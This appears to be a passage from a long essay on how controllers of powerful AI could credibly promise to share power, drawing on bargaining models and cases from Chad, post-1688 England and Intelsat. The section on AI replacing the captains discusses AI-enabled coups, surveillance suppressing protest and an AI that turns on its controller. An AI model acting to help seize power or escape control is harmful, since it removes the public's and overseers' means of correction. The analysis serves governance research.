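Recipients can use the same means that protect them to attack the controller. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry among three warring parties. The new minister of defence used his troops against the government and defeated it in 1982. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect of sharing power, and shows that it can make a ruler prefer facing a revolt to making a deal.

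Write *d* for the fraction of output that fighting destroys and *Δp* for the increase in the opposition's chance of winning once it has a share of power. The ruler shares power only if

*Δp* × (1 − *d*) ≤ *d*

If fighting destroys a quarter of output, the ruler will accept a deal only if it raises the opposition's chance of winning a fight by no more than 33 percentage points. Suppose that chance starts at 60%, so the ruler can expect 30% of output if he fights now. If the deal raised the opposition's chance to 90%, he would keep 32.5% by sharing, so he would share. If it raised the chance to 95%, he would keep less than 29%, so he would rather fight now, while he is stronger.

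Both sides would be better off if the opposition could promise not to use all its new strength, but nobody would believe that promise either. Similarly, a founder may reasonably worry about what an assembly would do with full control of the company, including to the founder. The recipients therefore have an interest in limiting their own power, or in asking for powers better suited to defence than to attack. A right to veto charter changes would help them keep what they had without letting them take over daily management.

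Paine adds that an opposition that expects a generous deal next time may accept a temporary payment now. Knowing this, the ruler sometimes withholds the deal and bets that the opposition will wait, but sometimes the opposition revolts. A believable promise to hand over power later can therefore reduce the pressure on the ruler to do so.

In an extension of the model, the ruler gets occasional chances to take back what he conceded. Arming the opposition can then help keep the peace by making those chances rarer. Whether this outweighs the new danger of attack depends on how much the added strength helps in defence. Under this theory, the recipients need enough power to punish a broken promise, but not so much that the controller would rather fight than hand it over.

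### English borrowing after 1688

England's public debt is the most famous test of these ideas. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded an extension. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II's government suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

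North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the settlement after the revolution of 1688 was self-enforcing. Parliament's side had by then dethroned two kings, Charles I and James II, and the settlement specified what conduct would get a future king deposed. In return, Parliament voted enough taxes for William III to fight a major war against France, which gave him less reason to break the settlement.

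Lenders gained their own way to punish a default in 1694, when the subscribers to a new government loan formed the Bank of England. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments too, and the government would have struggled to use the money it was still borrowing. Investors took up two-thirds of the Bank's first loan within three days. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £78 million in 1750. Prices were slightly lower in 1750 than in 1688, so inflation does not explain the increase.

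Later researchers have disputed much of this, including the fall in interest rates that many accounts treat as proof. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after the revolution, and that rates swung with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. The economic historian Greg Clark found no break in the rates on government debt after 1688, according to *1689: Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*, an essay on the controversy. Other critics date the important reforms to before the revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, addresses these objections and bases the case for 1688 on different constitutional reforms. Meng and colleagues, who draw on his later work, mention budgets that lapsed after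 a year and parliamentary control of military funding.

The growth of the debt is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government at war needs to borrow more, and one with new taxes can carry more debt without becoming more honest. The high risk premium rules out the simple account in which lenders worried less once Parliament had bound the king. But it doesn't settle whether the king's promises became more credible, since lenders might reasonably charge more to a borrower that owed many times as much as before.

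Stasavage finds that England's credibility with its creditors after 1688 varied with which party controlled the two houses of Parliament. Creditors had less to fear when their allies were in the majority. If he is right, a body with the power to punish a breach protects a promise only while the people who control that body want the promise kept. The recipients of a handover would need to ask who will sit in the institution that is supposed to defend them, and who chooses those people.

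North and Weingast also think the uprising against Charles I would probably have failed if the English Crown had had a standing army like the French king's. Parliament could punish the king because he did not have enough soldiers of his own.

### When AI can replace the captains

Myerson remarks that an absolute leader who could replace any captain at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them. For the same reason, the courtiers in his model must watch whom the leader recruits. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would be almost free replacements. In Myerson's example, machines that fought as well as 30 captains and cost nothing would raise the value of ruling from 100 to 600. Real machines need expensive chips and electricity, but a leader would not have to promise them a share of power.

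Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this idea to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that a small group could use AI to take over a country, because AI systems loyal to its leaders could replace the people whose cooperation a coup has always required. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of companies' internal use of AI, also predicts that such a coup would need few conspirators. It describes a slower route too, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and the company gains power over it without having planned to.

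Soldiers and police restrain governments even when nobody is planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two ways they do this. A government cannot treat its security forces or their families too badly, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state predict and stop protests before they had any effect.

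That would remove the threat that Acemoglu and Robinson's elites were responding to. As long as the poor can still revolt occasionally, the elite has reason to give them the vote precisely because those chances are rare. Once the poor can never revolt, the elite has no reason to give them votes or money.

Supporters should therefore bargain while a controller still needs them. Myerson's captains negotiate before the first battle, when the leader can offer only promises. OpenAI's staff still had such leverage in 2023, and if they expect AI to take over their work, they have a reason to insist on enforceable terms now. But they may ask for shares or cash instead of a public assembly. Payment in advance protects employees against a broken promise but doesn't help the people who were to receive control. It could even leave those people worse off, since an employee with no outstanding claim on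 the company has less reason to monitor it.

### What a controller would still need

A controller without human staff would still need chips from manufacturers, electricity, buildings, customers and the tolerance of the state in which it operated. A government that used AI to replace its own army might still need foreign suppliers and allies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts permanent domination must explain why the available means of correction would fail, since a concentration of power alone does not show that they would.

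Suppliers differ in how quickly they could punish a breach. A chipmaker that refused to sell the next generation of chips would resemble Myerson's weak court, because the controller could keep using the chips it had, perhaps for years, and might use that time to find another supplier or make its own. The owner of a leased data centre, or the company that powers it, could act more like a strong court by cutting the controller off at once. Leasing could therefore make the controller's promises more believable, even though it looks like a weakness in a company's accounts.

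But suppliers would have to act together. If one manufacturer refuses to sell and another agrees, the refusal does the controller little harm. Each supplier needs to learn of the breach, agree that it is one and expect the others to act. Suppliers also have to want to act, and a landlord who gets the rent on time has no obvious reason to defend an assembly, just as courtiers need not defend outsiders. A controller that wanted people to trust it could write the handover into its leases and supply contracts, so that missing a deadline gave its suppliers the right to stop supplying it, though they would still have to be willing to lose a very large customer.

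The state is probably the most powerful of these restraints on a company. It is less reliable if officials depend on the company's systems, and no help if the state is the controller. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they cannot threaten or punish an autonomous AI system as they would a person, and because they will face growing numbers of citizens whom AI has made redundant and resentful. But resentful citizens endanger a government only if they can organise, and surveillance may prevent that.

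A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. A cautious ruler might therefore keep human officers and engineers as a safeguard against the AI, and these people would keep some of their old leverage. A reckless ruler might dismiss them and later lose control of the AI. That would not return power to the public, because an AI system that turned on its controller would have no particular reason to keep the controller's promises.

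## Agreeing before anyone knows who will hold the power

While several companies or states are competing to build the most powerful AI, none of them knows whether it will have power to share or have to ask others for some. Each may therefore accept terms that the eventual winner would refuse. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", by imagining that they do not know their own place in society. Competitors in a race do not have to imagine this, because they do not yet know their future place, but their uncertainty will not last long.

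### A sure share or a gamble

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever of them first built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They expect both sides to find this appealing, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

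Whether a rival prefers a sure 20% of the power to a one-in-five chance of all of it depends on how much the rival values each additional slice. Suppose the value of a share is its square root. The sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.447, while the gamble is worth 0.2, a one-in-five chance of a value of 1. This rival would prefer any sure share above 4% to the gamble. If value is proportional to the share, both options are worth 0.2 and the rival has no preference. A rival who mainly wants to dominate might value a share at its square. The sure 20% would then be worth 0.04, and the rival would gamble.

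Most people are cautious with money. Economists measure this caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who values wealth in proportion to its amount and 0.5 for someone who values it by its square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the index is usually above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. The square root therefore assumes less caution about wealth than people usually show, but power may be different. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that many actors care about their position relative to others, a desire that abundance cannot satisfy.

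Even a rival who values power in proportion to how much they hold should sign if racing is dangerous enough. If the race had a one-in-ten chance of ruining everything for everybody, the gamble would be worth 0.18, less than the guaranteed share of 0.2.

Rivals seldom have equal chances. Under the square-root assumption, a side that expects to win with probability *p* will accept any sure share above *p*². With two rivals, this leaves 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the total to bargain over:

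| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A deal becomes harder to reach as the outcome becomes clearer, and overconfidence can make one impossible even sooner. If both sides think they have a 75% chance of winning, each will demand a share of at least 56%, so no division can satisfy both. This is a danger among founders of AI companies, because starting one takes confidence.

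### After somebody has won

Suppose five equal rivals sign the agreement and one of them wins. The winner can keep everything, worth 1, or hand over four-fifths and keep a share worth 0.447. By the condition for keeping a promise once, the expected penalty for reneging would have to be at least 0.553, more than half the value of total power. Uncertainty about who will win can explain why all five sign, but something else has to make the winner comply. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the winner would no longer have an incentive to share, so they speak of a *binding* agreement.

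Early agreement is still valuable, because rivals who are all fairly weak can set up courts, voting rights or technical controls that they could never impose on a winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to domestic politics as well. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will do more to keep it.

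The parties to an early agreement can also drop it before it is needed. A clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause back to 2019 and reports that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. The clause might have benefited the public, but the deal was between two companies, and the public had no vote on dropping it. Recipients who are not parties to an agreement need some way to block changes to it.

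### Governments that expect to lose office

Democratic politicians face a milder version of the same choice. Many governments have given up power by creating courts that can strike down their laws. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg explained this as insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants a court to protect it in opposition, even if the same court obstructs it in office. It would not need this protection if it were sure of winning.

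In South Korea, one of his cases, politicians agreed on a new constitution with a constitutional court in the autumn of 1987, shortly before a presidential election that any of three main candidates might have won. Roh Tae-woo won with about 37% of the vote.

Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg (2014) tested the theory more widely in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. The share of constitutions that let courts set aside legislation rose from 38% in 1951 to 83% in 2011. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for influence from abroad, they found that adoption was linked to domestic electoral politics, but found no such link with federalism or the spread of international norms. This supports the insurance theory, although such data cannot show what politicians privately expected, and a country can adopt constitutional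 review on paper and then ignore its courts.

The political scientist Maria Popova (2010) found that competition had the opposite effect. *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence* compares how Russian and Ukrainian courts decided disputes over the registration of parliamentary candidates in the early 2000s. Ukraine's politics were more competitive, but its courts were less independent. Popova argues that politicians who might lose office have more to gain from a compliant judge today. A close race in AI could likewise make rivals keener on a sharing agreement but also more tempted to cheat.

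Elections also recur, while a race for a decisive strategic advantage may be won only once. In the model in Matthew Stephenson's *When the Devil Turns* (2003), parties keep respecting independent courts only if they continue to compete for office and are patient and risk-averse. The party in power obeys the court because it will probably need the court's protection later. AI companies that overtake each other every few months are in a similar position. But a controller that no longer expected to lose would not have this reason to accept limits on its power.

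### The host-state problem

Even if the winner is a company that wants to keep its word, its government can ban its products, give it orders or seize it. Because of this host-state problem, any company's promise to share control depends on what its government will allow.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in February 2026. The US Department of War wanted to use the Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without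 the restrictions. Congress passed that law in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, as Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) explains.

After Anthropic refused, the government applied the supply chain risk label, told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Six months later the district court ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the label in a separate case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Courts can evidently restrain a host government, but slowly and unreliably.

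The restrictions existed only in a contract. The district court noted that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used its models. An assembly that took over Anthropic's rights would have had the same weakness.

In June the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to disable both for all users. The controls lasted about two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, describes this approach as essentially a licensing system whose rules officials seemed to be making up as they went along. If Anthropic had belonged to a worldwide assembly, the assembly would have faced the same order.

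A host government can also use its powers to make a controller keep its promises, and the public may sometimes need the government to stop a dangerous model. So any plan for early agreement has to leave the host able to regulate the project but unable to take it over. The main proposals for advanced AI differ in how seriously they attempt this.

### A promise to give away a windfall

The oldest of these proposals is the windfall clause, which would share a company's profits but not its power. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, designed it to work like an income tax, with brackets tied to world output:

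| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in that bracket to be donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next bracket and $464 billion on the rest, or $488 billion in total. But a company signing in 2019 would have thought such profits very unlikely. Assuming a 1% chance of earning them and discounting future payments at 10% a year, they estimate the expected cost at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

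Signing early also makes a pledge easier to defend legally. American courts judge a corporate gift by what it seemed likely to cost when the directors approved it, so a pledge that would look reckless just before a windfall can be reasonable if they approve it decades earlier.

The same uncertainty makes the pledge hard to enforce. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, points out that courts disregard losses they consider "remote speculation", and a judge sceptical about AI might put a future windfall in that category. The company could also sell its technology to an honest buyer that had never signed the clause, and a court would not make the company break that sale. Recipients who had given nothing in return for the pledge could not ask a court to order the company to carry it out.

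Damages are meant to compensate, so they would at most equal what the company owed. If there were a 60% chance that a court would award the full $488 billion, and legal fees were $1 billion, breaking the promise would cost the company about $294 billion on average, about $194 billion less than keeping it. The recipients could not write a bigger penalty into the contract, because English courts refuse to enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest.

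The clause would also do little to restrain a host government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could release a company from its payments if taxes and donations together became too heavy. A government could then tax the windfall and spend it at home, and the company could stop donating without breaking its word. That would leave little for other countries, even though O'Keefe and colleagues consider payments across borders a primary advantage of the clause over most taxes.

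No leading AI company appears to have signed. The law student shelved the project in 2023, and by 2026 American politicians were discussing public ownership of shares instead. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had expressed interest in government stakes, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Kahn reported that OpenAI had discussed an idea under which it and other leading companies would contribute shares to a national fund, perhaps modelled on the one that gives Alaskans a share of their state's oil wealth. Sanders wanted to take as much as 50% of each company.

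The clear advantage of shares is that a company can transfer them before the windfall arrives, when it still has little reason to resist. But a national fund that held them would exclude most of humanity, and it would make the host government a part-owner of companies that other countries hoped it would leave alone.

### Shares that anyone can buy

In Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including rivals of the host country. In one version, the only developer is an American company, AGI Corp, and no foreign country may own more than a set share, perhaps 20%.

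An investor who buys 1% of every serious contender today will own 1% of the winner, whichever it is. This has an advantage over a promise among rivals because the investor does not need the winner to agree to anything later. Existing property law protects the stake, and Bostrom thinks such law may be sturdier than institutions invented specially for AGI.

He also argues that the model would spread influence more widely than nationalisation. He estimates the Gini coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, so ownership would be extremely unequal either way.

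The comparison also favors the model more on income than on control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the most powerful class could go to founders and other key parties. If their shares made up 1% of all shares and everyone else's carried one vote each, they would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would ideally distribute votes widely too. But a controller who adopted his structure could still keep control after selling shares to half the world.

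To address the host-state problem, Bostrom proposes that the US government promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise AGI Corp, impose punitive taxes on it or force out foreign shareholders. The company would place data centres and intellectual property abroad, and a group of foreign governments might hold keys that could shut down its American data centres if enough of them objected. Above all, influential people in many countries would own shares and lose money if a government confiscated the company. Multinationals do the same when they build in countries with unreliable courts, by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors.

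Defence contractors have protected themselves fairly well by lobbying and by spreading factories across politically important districts. Bostrom admits that an AGI company would be a more tempting target, since it might earn huge profits, employ few people and be blamed for mass unemployment.

Investors are also more reliable at protecting money than votes. A government could buy AGI Corp from them at a generous price and then run it alone. Many shareholders would be content with that, but the people who had counted on a say in the company's decisions would lose it.

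### Votes for a coalition of governments

Forethought proposes bringing the host government into the agreement. It thinks that if a private company seems likely to build AGI first, the government will probably step in anyway and hastily create a project without other countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) therefore sketches a treaty organisation, inspired by the satellite consortium Intelsat, that governments could have ready in case the political mood suddenly changed. The paper presents this design as work in progress, with many details expected to be wrong.

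Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the rules, whether or not they joined, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes.

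Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, setting limits on its values or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it appears. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the vote alone. The main protection would then be the founders' separate approval, for which the United States would need five of the other eight founders.

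The square-root rule implies that the United States would prefer this deal if it thought its chance of winning everything alone was below about 72%. This estimate treats its 52% very roughly as a share of power. A more confident government would need further incentives. Forethought suggests sharing costs and guaranteeing supplies of chips, along with threats, such as refusing to sell the lithography machines that chipmakers need. Forethought thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

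To stop the United States from taking over once AGI was built, the project would place half its computing capacity in other member countries and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the complete weights. A contract alone could not give a company this kind of protection against its own government. The protection would still depend on the switches working and on foreign leaders being willing to defy a much stronger ally.

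The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to settle permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought expects people to design better institutions once they have had more time to think and AGI to help them. But if AGI came first, the members would negotiate those arrangements already knowing who had gained most from it. The United States could then demand better terms in return for staying, and the others would need enough power of their own to refuse.

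## Stages, triggers and who decides that they have been met

A controller can also hand over power a little at a time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why this might help. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays first risks a million dollars if the other breaks the agreement. If they take turns making small donations, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep paying because the other would otherwise stop.

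Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) added doubt about motives. In his model, some partners want a lasting relationship and others will take what they can and leave, and nobody can tell them apart at first. Even very suspicious partners can get started if the stakes begin low, because an early betrayal then does little damage and each period without one gives both sides more reason for trust.

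But the stakes have to grow slowly. A cheat who values next year's gains at 90% of this year's will wait if the amount he could take is growing by more than about 11% a year. A controller whose AI systems are rapidly becoming more powerful therefore has reason to behave well through the small early steps, even if it intends to cheat later.

### A handover in ten steps

Suppose a founder promises to transfer control of a company in ten yearly steps, and values each tenth of control at 10. Each year, staff, investors and governments provide cooperation worth 15 to the founder, who is due to transfer the next tenth at the end of the year. If the founder misses a step, these groups stop cooperating for good and the founder keeps the remaining control. For simplicity, assume the founder values future benefits as much as present ones.

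If the whole transfer fell due at once, with no cooperation to follow, the founder would gain 100 by refusing, and only a penalty of at least 100 would prevent it. With ten steps, the founder weighs the control still in hand against the cooperation still to come:

| Step falling due | Control kept by stopping | Cooperation lost by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 135 |
| 5 | 60 | 75 |
| 7 | 40 | 45 |
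| 8 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The founder does better by continuing the handover for the first seven steps. At the tenth step, the founder has no future cooperation to lose and so keeps the last tenth.

That can unravel the whole plan. If people expect the founder to keep the last tenth, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth year. The founder then gains nothing by completing step 9, so nobody cooperates in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real people seldom reason this far ahead. When Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested a similar game in experiments published in 1992, the first player took the money at the first opportunity in only 37 of 662 games, but the players reached the end without anybody taking it in only 23. Small steps may keep a handover going for a while without finishing it.

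The last step is secure only if an earlier step gives the recipients a way to punish the founder. Suppose that step 7 lets them impose a penalty of 10, perhaps by cutting off the company's leased computing capacity. The founder then gains nothing by keeping the last tenth, and everyone can expect the plan to run to the end. The founder will still complete step 7, because future cooperation is worth 45 and stopping is worth only 40. If the recipients were due to get this power at step 9, the founder would stop before that step. Dividing the handover therefore reduces the penalty the recipients need from 100 to 10, but they must be able to impose it well before the end.

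Advanced AI could change these figures halfway through the transfer. If a new model unexpectedly doubled the value of each remaining tenth just before step 5, the founder would gain 120 and lose 75 by stopping. The recipients would already need the power to impose a penalty of 45. A schedule that looks safe at the start should therefore give recipients the power to punish much earlier than the original figures require.

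Control is also harder to divide than the example assumes. If a simple majority of votes decides everything, a founder who gives up 10% of the votes each year has full control for the first four years and loses it over the next two. The founder will be most tempted to stop just before losing control. Giving the recipients vetoes over particular decisions can make the change more gradual, because they get some real power while the founder still has a majority.

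### Dates, events and judgements

Each stage of a handover needs a trigger, which is the date, event or finding that starts it. A stage may also need a certifier, who decides whether its conditions have been met.

Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but people with enough power can postpone it. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law to turn the satellite organisation Intelsat into a private company, which then had to sell shares to the public by October 2001. GAO's 2004 audit for Congress, *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act*, reports that lawmakers and the communications regulator extended the deadline three times, to June 2005. There can be good reasons for an extension, which is partly why extensions are so useful to a controller who wants to delay. What happens if the date passes without agreement matters a great deal. The controller loses nothing by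 delaying if the old arrangement continues, but has to ask the recipients for more time if the controller's authority expires.

An event can track a power shift better than a date can, but the parties have to define it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) defines AGI as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is much stricter, requiring AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A system might meet the first definition years before the second. Under the second, a developer might also delay the event without breaking any rule, because it can influence what its system costs to run.

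The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had several versions of its trigger, which could have been met on different dates, before the two companies dropped it. Originally, OpenAI's own board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

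Judgement is the most flexible kind of trigger, but also the most dependent on who appoints the judges. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived, and its finding would start the five-year clock for permanent arrangements. The draft doesn't list choosing these experts as a major decision, so the United States could presumably do it alone with its 52% of the votes. The draft also sets a final date of 2045, so a committee friendly to the United States could delay the new arrangements but could not postpone that deadline.

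South Africa's negotiators left a similar judgement to a new constitutional court, while the US government set its own conditions for giving up oversight of the internet's naming system. Anthropic tied the growth of its trustees' power to both dates and funding. It is safer if the controller neither appoints nor pays the body that certifies that the conditions have been met, if that body must decide by a deadline, and if the handover goes ahead when it fails to decide. Even then, the controller may be able to ignore the body's finding unless the recipients can act on it themselves.

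### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a global system alone. It wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union and more influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that would mainly serve rich countries. Congress therefore created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 and instructed it to work with other nations.

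Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries formed Intelsat under temporary rules, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966). Comsat managed the satellites and cast the American votes. Each member's share of the votes depended on its estimated telephone traffic, including long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii, so the United States held about 60%. New members could take at most 17% of the total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

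The other members still had some power. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed the American vote plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, 8.5 points were enough if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them forever. All members also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and could own the ground stations on their territory.

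The Europeans accepted American control in return for a promise of new negotiations. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements within a year of the global system starting to operate, by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members would try to have new rules in force by the start of 1970. But the temporary rules would last until new ones replaced them, so a delay would leave Comsat in charge.

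*INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US government briefing, describes the modest American opening offer of 1967, which was to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and create an annual assembly of little importance. By the time the conference met in February 1969, Intelsat had 69 members, and most of them wanted a properly international organisation. The first head of the American delegation thought one meeting would be enough. The negotiations took 27 months, as Abbott Washburn, who led the delegation from the end of 1969, recalled in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that broke the deadlock. The new rules took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

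| | Interim rules, 1964 | Definitive rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Comsat | Comsat for up to six more years, then Intelsat's own executive |
| American votes | About 60%, and never below 50.5% | In line with use, up to 40% |
| Important decisions | The United States plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or all but three governors |
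| Separate international satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The 40% limit reduced the American share and meant that the United States could no longer win a vote on a substantive question alone. It could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but the other governors could overrule it if no more than three governors, including the American one, held out, however many votes those three had, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

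The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) sets fixed dates for the stages of Comsat's departure. Intelsat's governors had to commission reports from at least three management consultants around the world and recommend a new structure within four years. The assembly of member states had to adopt one within five. A director general would take charge a year before Comsat's contract ended, or by the end of 1976 if that was earlier, and the contract would end after six years. This time a delay would not automatically have kept Comsat in place. But the director general had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so Comsat could hope to keep some of it. Washburn remembered this as one of the hardest points to settle.

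The United States had several reasons to go through with the handover. According to Forethought's study, American negotiators had accepted making concessions later in exchange for early control. They cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellite technology, and everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. The United States also needed other countries to permit ground stations and to reserve radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country.

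Washburn told Seavey that Comsat's managers mostly thought the change inevitable, because membership was growing fast and the American share of traffic would fall anyway. He had the impression that Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, felt it as a personal defeat. By 1999 the American share was 22% (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*). Control of Intelsat was worth less to the United States every year, and a refusal could have broken up the membership that made a global system useful. Intelsat is therefore a fairly easy test of a staged handover, since a controller whose power was growing would have been much harder to persuade.

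### The next satellites

The United States soon bypassed the organisation it had given up control of. Under the 1973 rules, a member that wanted a separate international satellite system had to consult Intelsat's assembly, which would assess whether the system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm. The negotiators spent weeks debating this procedure, including whether to punish members who ignored the assembly's findings, but finally made the findings only recommendations.

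In November 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Intelsat responded with a resolution urging members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe, and all 108 other members supported it. The US communications regulator authorised a competitor anyway, and the American company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. By 1999 more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit, and fewer than 20 belonged to Intelsat. Undersea fibre-optic cables also took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic.

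The recipients controlled Intelsat, but they could not stop the old controller from licensing its replacement. A promise about AI would have the same gap if it left out the right to train the successor model.

The law of 2000 completed the change. Intelsat moved its satellites to a private company in 2001, and investors paid $5 billion for the business in 2005. A small treaty organisation survived to protect service to poor countries, but it had no satellites and had to rely on law and diplomacy. Katkin saw only a remote risk that the company would abandon these countries. In July 2025, the Luxembourg satellite operator SES announced that it had completed its purchase of Intelsat (SES, 2025). The 1973 settlement gave its members nearly three decades of shared control. That is a respectable result, but a promise to share control of AI permanently would need to last longer.

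### A shrinking lead and a growing one

People who design international AGI projects usually look to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. Forethought proposes Intelsat as a further model because AGI would mainly have commercial uses, but does not claim that it is clearly better. It also draws a lesson from how quickly Intelsat was set up. The United States committed itself in law to a global satellite system in August 1962, before discussing the idea with other countries, and had a signed agreement two years later. It could move this quickly because it negotiated with a small group and left the hardest disagreements for later.

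The comparison is weaker in other ways. AGI would matter far more to armies than communications satellites did, so governments would be more reluctant to share it. Governments also know less about building AI than they knew about satellites, which NASA and the military had helped to develop. But the United States depends on allies for AI chips and the machines that make them, whereas it had little need of foreign satellite technology. This gives the allies more bargaining power until the United States has its own supply or enough chips to finish building AGI.

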